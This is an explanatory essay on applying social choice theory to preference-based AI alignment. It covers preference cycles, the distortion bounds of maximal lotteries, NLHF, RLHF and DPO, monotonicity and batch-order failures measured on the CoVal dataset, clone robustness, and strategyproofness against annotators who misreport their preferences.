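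Many developers use AI judges instead of human annotators, and these judges can create cycles if the order of the options affects their choices. Zhu and colleagues showed six open-weight AI models each pair of images in both orders. Depending on the model, the judge chose the image in the same position both times for 44 to 87 per cent of pairs, so reversing the order reversed its preference. A judge that always chooses the first image will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders.

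Zhu and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which removes cycles of this kind. Even then, none of the six model judges agreed with the majority of designers more than 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The largest model had 33 billion parameters, so stronger models may be better judges.

Differences between prompts can also produce a cycle, even with a single consistent judge. Suppose one person ranks three models in the order A, B, C for programming; B, C, A for essays; and C, A, B for mathematics. If the three tasks are equally common, these rankings produce the same two-to-one cycle as Ana's, Bob's and Carla's. In arena data, where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, a cycle among the models can therefore appear even if people agree about every answer.

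In one comparison of methods for ranking models, allowing for differences between prompts helped more than allowing for cycles. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) used three judges with consistent preferences to compare ten language models on 8,742 prompts (*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*). They measured the margin by which each method's choice of models could lose to the best possible opponent. It averaged 0.423 for a single maximal lottery covering all prompts, 0.395 for a Bradley–Terry method that scored the models separately for each prompt, and 0.380 for their own method, which allows for both cycles and differences between prompts.

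How researchers search for cycles also affects how many they find. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and length of output. The search covered every set of three measurements and every set of three models, and a subject counted if it had at least one cycle. The result shows a risk in combining benchmark scores, but it is not evidence about how often people's preferences form cycles.

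### What a reliable count would need

Many feedback datasets cannot show how often cycles arise. If annotators see only two responses to each prompt, the responses cannot form a cycle. No two people in PRISM rated the same item, so it cannot show majorities for particular responses.

The CoVal dataset is more suitable because about 17 people rank the same four responses to each prompt, with ties allowed. Holliday and colleagues report that 1,320 of its 1,399 profiles are "strongly connected", meaning that a chain of preferences leads from any response to any other. Each link in the chain needs only one annotator, whereas each link in a majority cycle needs a majority, so the 1,320 figure is not a count of majority cycles.

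If 17 people ranked four responses at random without ties, about one profile in six, or roughly 230 in CoVal, would have no Condorcet winner. A much lower count would suggest that the annotators' preferences had something in common, but the remaining cycles could still be due to chance.

A panel of 17 is too small to establish that a cycle exists in the population. The smallest majority in a cycle of three cannot exceed two-thirds, so in a panel of 17 it contains at most 11 people. Even if the population were evenly split between two responses, 11 or more of the 17 would prefer a particular one about 17 per cent of the time. A panel would need at least 30 people for all three majorities to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, even if it divided evenly into Ana's, Bob's and Carla's rankings. For the 45, 35 and 20 per cent population, in which one majority is only 55 to 45, it would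 need several hundred.

A reliable study of how often cycles arise would have about 1,000 people rank the same responses to each prompt. It would sample the responses from a model at random and include both routine and controversial prompts. Some participants would rank the responses again a week or two later, so that researchers could separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency.

The researchers could then count the cycles in random subgroups of 5, 17, 100 and 500 people. If cycles nearly disappeared as the groups grew, most of those in the small groups would be sampling errors. If the rate levelled off above zero, some would be real. The study should also distinguish cycles that leave no Condorcet winner from cycles among options that all lose to one. Both kinds prevent a reward model from matching every majority, but only the first makes a maximal lottery choose at random. The method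 could be tried on the existing sushi data, in which about 5,000 people ranked the same ten items.

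## Which target leaves people better off on average

Even a developer who knew exactly what share of people preferred each response in every pair might not know which response does people the most good, because comparisons don't show how strong those preferences are.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a cake recipe. Response X includes detailed allergy advice, and response Y leaves it out. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and their choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. They pick X with probability σ(β(u(X) − u(Y))), where the choice sharpness β measures how closely their choices follow their utilities. With β = 5, two different populations might look like this:

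| | Share of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 32% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| | 68% | 0 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Second population | 32% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| | 68% | 0.2 | 0 | 73% |

X wins half of its comparisons in both populations. But the average utility is 0.32 for X and 0.14 for Y in the first population, and these values are reversed in the second. Asking more people one question each would not reveal which option has the higher average, because the result would still be a tie.

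Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the choice curve. If the chance of picking X rose in a straight line with the utility difference, the win rate would determine the average difference. But the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. In the example, a utility difference of 1 is five times as large as a difference of 0.2, but it moves the chance only about twice as far from 50 per cent.

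Annotators sometimes choose the response they like less, and these choices are therefore useful, because they are the only sign that a preference is mild. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, a difference of 0.2 would count as much as a difference of 1. For the same reason, the model cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with a mild preference.

### The worst-case ratio

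Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where that ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the highest achievable average. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and treats each prompt separately.

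If the policy may move as far as it likes from the reference policy, the distortion of a maximal lottery is exactly

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a lower figure. RLHF and DPO follow the Borda count in this setting. Their distortion is at most D(β)², and for large β it is at least about β, or twice that of the maximal lottery.

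| β | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick the worst response over the best in one per cent of comparisons between the two. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for the maximal lottery. They consider this distortion reasonable for a worst case.

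### Why the maximal lottery has the better guarantee

The proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. For utility differences between 0 and 1, the curve bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line that joins its two ends. With β = 5, the tangent has a slope of 1.25 and the other line has a slope of 0.4933. For any person and any responses y and z, it follows that

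σ(5(u(y) − u(z))) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · u(y) − 0.4933 · u(z).

If the person prefers y, the tangent gives a limit of 1.25 · (u(y) − u(z)), and reducing the coefficient on u(z) from 1.25 to 0.4933 can only raise that limit. If they prefer z, the other line gives a limit of 0.4933 · (u(y) − u(z)), and increasing the coefficient on u(y) from 0.4933 to 1.25 can only raise it.

If we draw y from the maximal lottery and z from the policy with the highest average utility, then average over people, the left-hand side cannot be negative, because no policy beats a maximal lottery. So 1.25 times the lottery's average utility is at least 0.4933 times the best achievable average. The best achievable average is therefore at most 1.25/0.4933, or about 2.53, times the lottery's.

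The same argument gives a weaker result for the Borda winner, which may lose to the best policy. We know only that it does well against the mix of responses in the dataset, so the proof has to compare the Borda winner with that mix and then the mix with the best response. Each comparison can lose a factor of 2.53, so together they can lose a factor of 6.42.

Gölz and colleagues show that no method can do better than 2.53 by extending the kind of population in the recipe example to many responses. A minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at some small amount h. If the minority is the right size, every comparison is a tie, so a method can only guess which response is special, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. With h = 0.2, the special response has 2.34 times the average utility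 of the others, and the ratio approaches 2.53 as h shrinks.

### Limits on moving away from the reference policy

Developers usually keep the trained model close to the reference policy, and this can make RLHF much worse. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with β = 5:

| | Utility for 3% of people | Utility for 97% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
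| c | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |

Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c, the best response. A tight limit on drift from that policy then leaves the developer to choose between a and b. If c makes up 99 per cent of the responses that annotators see, the scores of a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. Response b wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with c, mostly because of the minority's choices, and a wins 3.2 per cent. RLHF therefore favours b, although a's average utility is more than six times b's. In a similar example with β = 10, it is 500 times b's.

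In general, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β under such a limit. If the developer also chooses the two responses in each comparison together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

NLHF keeps the guarantee of D(β) in all these cases, because the proof only requires that the trained policy does not lose to the best policy within the limit. In the example, NLHF compares a with b directly, and 71 per cent of people pick a. The guarantee also holds with the usual KL penalty, but only against policies that are no further from the reference policy than the trained policy is. It doesn't show that the penalty has a sensible strength. The guarantee is for the exact equilibrium, which practical training sometimes misses.

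The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the model normally produces. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Kazusato Oko and colleagues proved in 2026 that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy and the developer caps extreme scores. That is the same rate as for NLHF, though possibly with a larger constant. Developers often collect comparisons from the model they are about to train, so the exponential result is mainly a warning against reusing data from a different model.

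### Ordinary cases

A large ratio can correspond to a small loss. With β = 5 and h = 0.01 in the many-response example, the special response has an average utility of 0.025 and the others have 0.010. The ratio is 2.5, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding one half to every utility would not change anyone's choices, but it would lower the ratio to 1.03.

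A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result in a typical population. In the earlier population, 45 per cent share Ana's ranking, 35 per cent share Bob's and 20 per cent share Carla's. If everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their third 0, the average utility is 0.63 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.45 for C. With β = 5, the Borda count picks A. The maximal lottery picks A 29 per cent of the time, B 3 per cent and C 68 per cent, so its average utility is 0.50, a fifth less than the Borda count's, despite its better worst-case guarantee.

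The Borda count does well because it ranks responses exactly by average utility when everyone's utilities are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, people choose consistently, and each response is compared against a uniform mix of responses. It does badly when a few people care far more than everyone else, or when the mix of opponents is badly unbalanced. Without evidence about how people's utilities are distributed, a developer cannot tell from the theory which target will produce the higher average utility for actual users, only which target is safer when nothing is known about the distribution.

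### When the average hides a group

A policy with high average utility can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey and colleagues therefore calculate distortion separately for each group, dividing the average utility the group would get from its own best lottery by the average utility it actually gets.

A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different groups different lotteries, much as personalisation does for individuals. This is harder when groups overlap, because a person in several groups still receives only one response. Training a separate lottery for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 lotteries, with very little data for most of them. Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which keeps one lottery for each group and serves each user a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries. After a user makes a comparison, the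 algorithm updates the lottery and weight of every group the user belongs to.

With enough data, GLHF gives every group the guarantee D(β) at the same time. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but covering a group half as large takes about twice as many comparisons in total. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

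Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise and having children. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The algorithms learned from one comparison per person or simulated person, and the ratings of others served as utilities for the evaluation. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group:

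| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, NLHF left the population better off on average than choosing a coffee at random, but it made several groups worse off. Random choice did poorly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

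These results come from comparisons without noise, where the theory gives no guarantee. When the researchers added noise with β = 4, NLHF's figure for the worst-served group in the coffee test was 1.27, much better than the 2.07 that the theory guarantees for the population as a whole at that β. The tests limited how far each lottery could move from equal probabilities, which also limits the damage a bad method can do. They did not include RLHF, so they don't show whether NLHF or RLHF gives people a higher average in practice.

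### Maximal lotteries on leaderboards

Researchers also use maximal lotteries to compare whole models. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects users' choices between anonymous models' answers and ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, as RLHF does to score responses. Gölz and colleagues' results therefore apply, and the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking depends on which models users compare.

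A maximal lottery over models picks out a top tier, the models with nonzero probability, instead of producing a ranking. It also prevents companies from crowding out a rival by releasing many identical versions of one model.

Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that the top tier can serve some users badly. They analysed LMArena votes on 23 models from April to July 2025 and grouped the votes by prompt language. When they pooled the votes, 71 per cent of which came from English prompts, the maximal lottery gave all the probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

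They then calculated a robust lottery. For any lottery and any language, some rival model does best against it. The robust lottery makes the worst of these results across the languages as good as possible. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 per cent, DeepSeek R1 30 per cent, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27 per cent and Claude Opus 4 7 per cent. The table shows each lottery's win rate against its strongest rival in each language, which can be at most 50 per cent:

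| Prompt language | Votes | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

Russian and Chinese speakers appear to gain much more than the others lose, but the low figures may be partly due to chance. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so each pair has only about 14 Russian votes on average. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally matched with all 22 rivals, its lowest win rate with 14 votes per pair would usually be around 30 per cent or less.

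Khalaf and colleagues partly address this by testing the lotteries on votes they had set aside. The robust lottery still improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly worsened them for the best-served ones. Its overall win rate also fell less on the new votes, by about two percentage points compared with six for the maximal lottery. They found similar improvements in HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' ethnic groups, and in a dataset of answers that used web search.

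Developers can choose how cautious to be by setting what share of the population's weight may shift between groups. A share of zero gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and a share of one protects against any mix of groups. Robust lotteries lack population-consistency, one of the two requirements that singled out maximal lotteries, so a developer who wants to protect groups has to give up part of the original case for maximal lotteries. Robust lotteries also still use only win rates, so they treat a group that slightly dislikes a model the same as one that the model fails completely.

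### What richer feedback adds

Asking each person for more comparisons can reveal information that a single comparison can't, but only if the training method takes into account which answers came from the same person. The Borda count and maximal lotteries pool all the answers and ignore who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove that these methods can do no better than D(β) in the worst case, however many comparisons each person makes.

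If two comparisons per person reveal the mix of preferences in a population, as they can under the structural assumptions mentioned earlier, a developer could aim for something other than the highest average utility, such as the highest product of utilities. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A developer who wants to avoid large differences between people would choose the first.

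The recipe example shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose we ask each person to compare X and Y twice, and their two answers are independent. In both populations, 36 per cent of people pick X both times and 36 per cent pick Y both times, so we still can't tell the populations apart. If we ask three times, 33 per cent of the first population always pick X and 27 per cent always pick Y. These figures are reversed in the second population, so we can now tell which response has the higher average utility. Real annotators would probably remember their first answer and repeat it, so a developer would need to ask about different but related responses. A developer could also have people choose the best of three responses, which Halpern and colleagues say can identify the population's preferences under suitable assumptions.

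Developers could also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold b for one option or the other. It builds up at an average rate equal to the difference in utility between the options, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. If we ignore the response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

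Echenique and colleagues estimate the average utility difference between two responses by counting each choice as +1 or −1, multiplying it by a weight that depends on the response time, and taking the average. Quick choices get much more weight than slow ones. If the threshold is known, the estimate is correct on average for any mix of preferences, even with one anonymous choice per person. In the recipe example, the estimate would reveal the minority's strong preference, and with enough data the distortion would fall to 1. They also show how to estimate an unknown threshold from the response times.

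They tested the method on simulated data and on an existing dataset in which people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. The method did as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance, while a method that used only the choices remained biased even with more data.

The method may be harder to apply to chatbot answers. Its main version assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person would appear to have a weak preference. Long answers also take time to read, which the developer would have to separate from decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. However, annotators who knew that quick answers counted for more could gain influence by clicking faster. Standard alignment datasets don't yet include response times, so researchers can't test the method on them.

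## How each target reacts to changed preferences and added responses

Monotonicity requires that if someone moves a response up in their ranking, training on their feedback does not make the model give that response less often. Kim and colleagues' proportional rule meets this requirement, and DPO meets it however strong the KL penalty is. NLHF, which scores each response by how often people prefer it to the policy's own responses, meets it only with a much stronger KL penalty than developers normally use.

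Holliday and colleagues found that when everyone ranks all the responses, NLHF is monotonic for every population if and only if τ is at least 1/8. When people may leave some pairs uncompared, as they do in most feedback datasets, τ must be at least 3/8. Munos and colleagues tried only four values of τ, all between 0.005 and 0.02. Raising τ to 1/8 would undo most of the training, because a lead of 0.1 in expected margin would multiply a response's odds by only about 1.5, compared with about 500 at τ = 0.008, the value they used for their main results.

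### How extra support can backfire

Suppose 100 people rank three responses like this:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| C, A, B | 30 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 |

A beats B by a margin of 0.4, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.2. Each response's probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A and B get 25 per cent each and C gets 50. Now the ten people in the last row move A up one place, above B, which raises A's margin over B to 0.6 and leaves the other margins unchanged. The lottery now gives A and B 20 per cent each and C 60.

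A's probability falls because the mix of responses it faces changes. Against the old mix, A would now win by 0.05 on average (0.25 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2). But no response can beat a maximal lottery, so the new lottery has to include more of C, the only response that beats A. C's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent and B's share falls, which cancels A's gain.

The KL penalty limits how far the mix can move. If the reference policy gives each response the same probability, A's probability changes as follows:

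| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 37% | 39% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 27% | 22% |
| Maximal lottery | 25% | 20% |

With the stronger penalty, the mix hardly changes and A benefits from its extra support. The limits of 1/8 and 3/8 come from the largest effect a changed mix can have. For any three responses x, y and z, this effect depends on the sum m(x, y) + m(y, z) + m(z, x). If everyone ranks all three, the sum cannot exceed 1, because no ranking agrees with all three preferences in a cycle. If different people compare each pair, all three majorities can be unanimous and the sum can reach 3. NLHF is monotonic when τ is at least an eighth of the maximum sum in each case. The 8 is the product of the 2 in the equilibrium formula's 2τ and a 4 that comes from p(1 − p) being at most 1/4 for any probability p.

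Moving a response up in a ranking can also lower its probability when the rankings are real. Holliday and colleagues took one profile from the CoVal dataset and moved a response up in one annotator's ranking. With τ = 0.01 and reference probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, the response's probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45. That base model gave another response 96 per cent of the probability, but the effect can also occur when the reference probabilities are equal. In a different profile with equal reference probabilities, the same kind of change cut a response's probability from 0.73 to 0.53.

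Researchers have known since Fishburn's work in 1984 that maximal lotteries are not monotonic. Holliday and colleagues point out that the conditions Brandl and colleagues used to single out maximal lotteries are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity. This weakens the voting-theory argument for NLHF, since a developer who cares how a method responds to support could reasonably start from different conditions. Holliday and colleagues do not conclude that developers should reject NLHF.

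### When a new supporter joins

When a new person joins the group, a response's probability should not fall if they rank it first, and should not rise if they rank it last. Voting theorists call these requirements positive and negative involvement. NLHF violates both for some populations at every value of τ, so a stronger penalty does not guarantee that either holds.

Take the earlier population of 100 people in which 45 share Ana's ranking, 35 share Bob's and 20 share Carla's. Suppose that more people join, all of whom rank the responses A, C, B:

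| New people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 9 | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| 11 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first nine supporters of A to join reduce its probability because they also prefer C to B, which weakens B, the only response that beats C. Two more supporters then make A the Condorcet winner. The first nine are not necessarily worse off for joining, since their second choice gains probability and their last choice loses almost all of it. But a developer who recruited them to give A more weight would have reduced its weight instead.

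DPO also fails at every penalty strength. This is more surprising, because DPO follows the Borda count under ideal conditions, and the Borda count handles new voters well. Suppose three people rank three responses A > C > B, C > A > B and C > B > A. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the odds that A is preferred to B at 3.14 to 1. A fourth person then joins with the ranking A > B > C. This person prefers A to B, yet the odds fall to 3 to 1, because they also prefer B to C, the strongest response so far, and this raises B's score more than A's.

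The change is small, but DPO can magnify it. At its default setting, DPO raises these odds to the tenth power and multiplies the result by the reference policy's odds. If the reference policy is 100,000 times as likely to give B as A, and practically never gives C, the new supporter reduces A's probability from 48 to 37 per cent.

Holliday and colleagues found much larger effects in CoVal by comparing results with and without each annotator. With reference probabilities from Mistral Nemo, including an annotator who ranked a response first lowered that response's DPO probability from 0.87 to 0.27. With Qwen2.5, including one who ranked a response last raised its DPO probability from 0.07 to more than 0.99. In both cases, the base model almost always gave a single response. With equal reference probabilities, DPO's failures in CoVal were negligible, but NLHF still had large ones, including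 a fall in one response's probability from 0.23 to 0.04.

### The order of two batches

Developers often train in stages, starting each stage from the model the previous stage produced. With DPO, the order of two batches of feedback makes no difference in theory, because each batch multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that depends only on that batch. Holliday and colleagues compare this to a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which a person who learns two facts ends up with the same beliefs whichever they learn first. NLHF has no such interpretation, because its factors also depend on the responses the policy currently gives.

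For example, suppose the preferences in one batch form an even cycle, while in the other batch 60 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them C, B, A. The reference policy gives each response the same probability, and τ is 0.01. If NLHF uses the cyclic batch first, the policy stays the same until the other batch raises A to almost 100 per cent. If it uses the cyclic batch second, A first rises to almost 100 per cent, and the cyclic batch then changes the policy to 36 per cent for A, 13 for B and 51 for C. If the batches are the same size, the maximal lottery for the combined feedback gives A and C 44 per cent each and B 11.

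When Holliday and colleagues divided one CoVal profile into two batches, the order of the batches determined which response received almost all the probability. Batch order is an erratic way to make recent feedback count for more, which a developer might want. Training on all the feedback together avoids the problem, provided the developer still has the earlier data.

Holliday and colleagues also describe a method, Borda-IPO, that meets all three requirements. It multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of the response's total Borda points, which a developer can calculate in one pass through the data. But it still has the Borda count's other weaknesses.

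### How often the failures occur in CoVal

In most of CoVal's 1,399 profiles, no single annotator can change the result noticeably. Holliday and colleagues therefore counted failures among the "sensitive" profiles, where a change by one annotator can move some probability by at least 0.01. They argue that failures would not be reassuringly rare if the only reason was that one person seldom matters. The table gives the number of sensitive profiles with a failure of at least 0.01, for τ = 0.01 and DPO's default setting:

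| Failure | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, moving a response up or down | 14 of 211 | 8 of 171 | 6 of 172 |
| NLHF, adding a person | 15 of 148 | 6 of 110 | 5 of 123 |
| DPO, adding a person | 22 of 158 | 16 of 105 | 21 of 107 |

Each kind of failure occurs in less than 2 per cent of all profiles. A typical failure changes a probability by roughly 0.05 to 0.1. NLHF with τ = 0.1 produced no failures of either kind.

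Order effects are far more common. With τ = 0.01, at least 18 to 21 per cent of profiles, depending on the base model, can be split into two batches whose order matters. The true share may be higher because Holliday and colleagues tested only some of the possible splits. In the median case, the two orders placed at least 35 per cent of the probability differently.

DPO's failures also appear in trained models. Adding a person backfired after training in 65 of the 67 cases where the theory predicted it would. With Nash-MD, large order effects appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases.

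Holliday and colleagues say the failures should make developers more modest about how well these methods align models, even when no failure occurs, though they are not suggesting that either method is fundamentally misconceived. They describe two possible attitudes, one that a failure matters only if it is frequent, and the other that even a rare failure casts doubt on the principle behind the method.

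The frequent order effects are a practical problem on either view. The other failures are harder to judge from CoVal, because one person is about 6 per cent of a typical panel. In a panel of 1,000, one person would rarely change the result, but a group that changed its mind together could still cause the same reversal, as the ten people in the first example did.

### Copies of the same answer

Adding responses can also change the result, even if they contain no new ideas. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to produce many versions of a few basic answers, varying the wording or the order of points. The number of versions in a dataset depends largely on how the developer sampled and filtered them.

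Under the Borda count, this number can decide the winner. In the population with 45, 35 and 20 people, A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with B and 45 per cent of those with C, while B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons with C. Suppose the model generates extra copies of C, and people are evenly split between the copies. The average win rates against the other responses are then:

| Versions of C | A | B | Each version of C |
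|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 42.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 54% | 54% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 52% | 56% | 48% |

With four versions of C, B overtakes A. B usually beats C and A usually loses to it, so each extra copy adds a comparison that B is likely to win and one that A is likely to lose. Anyone who controls which responses annotators see could therefore help B by adding copies of C, without producing any new argument for B.

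A maximal lottery avoids the problem when the copies are exact. It gives C 60 per cent before the copies are added, and can then divide this among the four versions of C in any way. Every other response has the same margin against each version, and the versions tie with one another, so the division does not change any expected margin. The total for C must remain 60 per cent because merging the copies in any maximal lottery for the larger set gives a maximal lottery for the original three responses, and there is only one of those.

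The protection is weaker for near-copies. Suppose the model generates A′, a slightly improved version of A. Most people rank the two versions next to each other and split evenly over which is better. But six of the 20 people who share Carla's ranking B, C, A place A′ above C, giving the ranking B, A′, C, A. A′ is then the Condorcet winner, because 51 per cent prefer it to C, 80 per cent prefer it to B and 53 per cent prefer it to A. The probability of choosing this kind of answer therefore rises from 30 to 100 per cent.

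Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect the lottery however close they are, but the effect on the two versions' combined probability is usually limited. If the original maximal lottery is unique, that combined probability approaches the original response's probability as the versions' win rates become more alike. How it is split between them is much less stable. If A′ does exactly as well as A against B and C, and a bare majority prefers A′ to A, A′ takes the whole share. That is harmless if the two versions give the same advice.

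In the example, six people in every hundred rank another response between A and A′. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) uses this share as one measure of how far two candidates are from being exact clones. The paper studies three single-winner rules that are unaffected by exact clones, including instant runoff and ranked pairs. With four or more candidates, near-clones can affect the result under each of these rules, however small the share. But in data from Scottish elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, the more similar two candidates were, the less likely it was that removing one would change the result.

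### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

A developer who wants to keep a reward model can give copies of a response less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-copies and proposed a correction. They represent each response as a point in a feature space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. When they fit the scores, they multiply each comparison by the weights of both responses.

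For example, three points at corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the last point at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The correction is therefore not exact at this distance, but it improves as the copy gets closer to the original.

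In the Borda example, suppose A, B and C each represent a third of the space. The four versions of C then share one third, and A ranks first again, as it did with a single version of C. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy always has a small effect on the scores if people's preferences change smoothly with the features.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard reward model scored descriptions of romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies, it scored descriptions of art highest. The weighted model's scores hardly changed. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem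 is.

The main difficulty is deciding which answers count as similar. "Take the job" and "don't take the job" share most of their words, so a poor set of features could treat them as copies. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that the guarantee holds only for the chosen features and distance measure. The method also gives unusual responses a lot of weight. A garbled answer unlike any other may represent a large part of the space, and every other response's score would then depend heavily on how often it beats the garbled one.

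### When people misreport their preferences

People who know how a method combines their preferences may be able to gain by misreporting them. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is almost unavoidable for rules that select a single response for every possible set of rankings. Their result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, shows that if at least three responses can win under such a rule and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship.

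Choosing at random helps only a little in preventing misreporting. In 1977, Gibbard studied rules that choose a lottery over responses and give no probability to a response if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. With three or more responses, such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that misreporting never raises anyone's expected utility, only if it is a random dictatorship. People may have different chances of being the dictator unless the rule treats everyone equally.

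Maximal lotteries must therefore reward some misreports, and the first example in this section contains one. Suppose the ten people who rank the responses C, B, A only pretend to prefer A to B. The probability of C, their favourite, rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and A and B fall from 25 to 20 per cent each. They gain whatever their exact utilities are, because their favourite becomes more likely and both others less likely. Even one of them acting alone would raise C to 51 per cent. They exploit the failure of monotonicity by falsely supporting A, which raises the probability of C, the response that beats A.

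To plan this, they need to know that the preferences form a cycle and which direction it runs. The Borda count is easier to exploit because people can rank their favourite's main rival last, as in the earlier colour example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that developers should treat feedback collection as part of the design, and choose the sampling, incentives and voting rule with manipulation in mind.

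*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two RLHF methods designed for groups with diverse preferences both reward misreporting. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost as bad as possible for the group. For example, this annotator might want a response that everyone else dislikes and that is the only one with a numbered list. Nobody, including the annotator, cares about numbered lists, but if the annotator claims to value them enormously, the method may select that response.

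They also prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Their proof outline considers dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed responses. Random dictatorship has the same worst case. If k people have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much, random dictatorship may give them only about 1/k of the utility of that second choice. Full protection against misreporting can therefore reduce average utility far more than misreporting would.

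Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. They fit a separate reward model for each annotator, as a weighted sum of features, and take the median weight for each feature across annotators. Suppose five people's weights for the feature "detail" are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average and the median are both 1. If the last person exaggerates and reports 13, the average rises to 3 but the median stays at 1. The method also allows for errors in the estimated weights by judging each policy on the least favourable values consistent with the data. The most anyone can gain by misreporting then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes.

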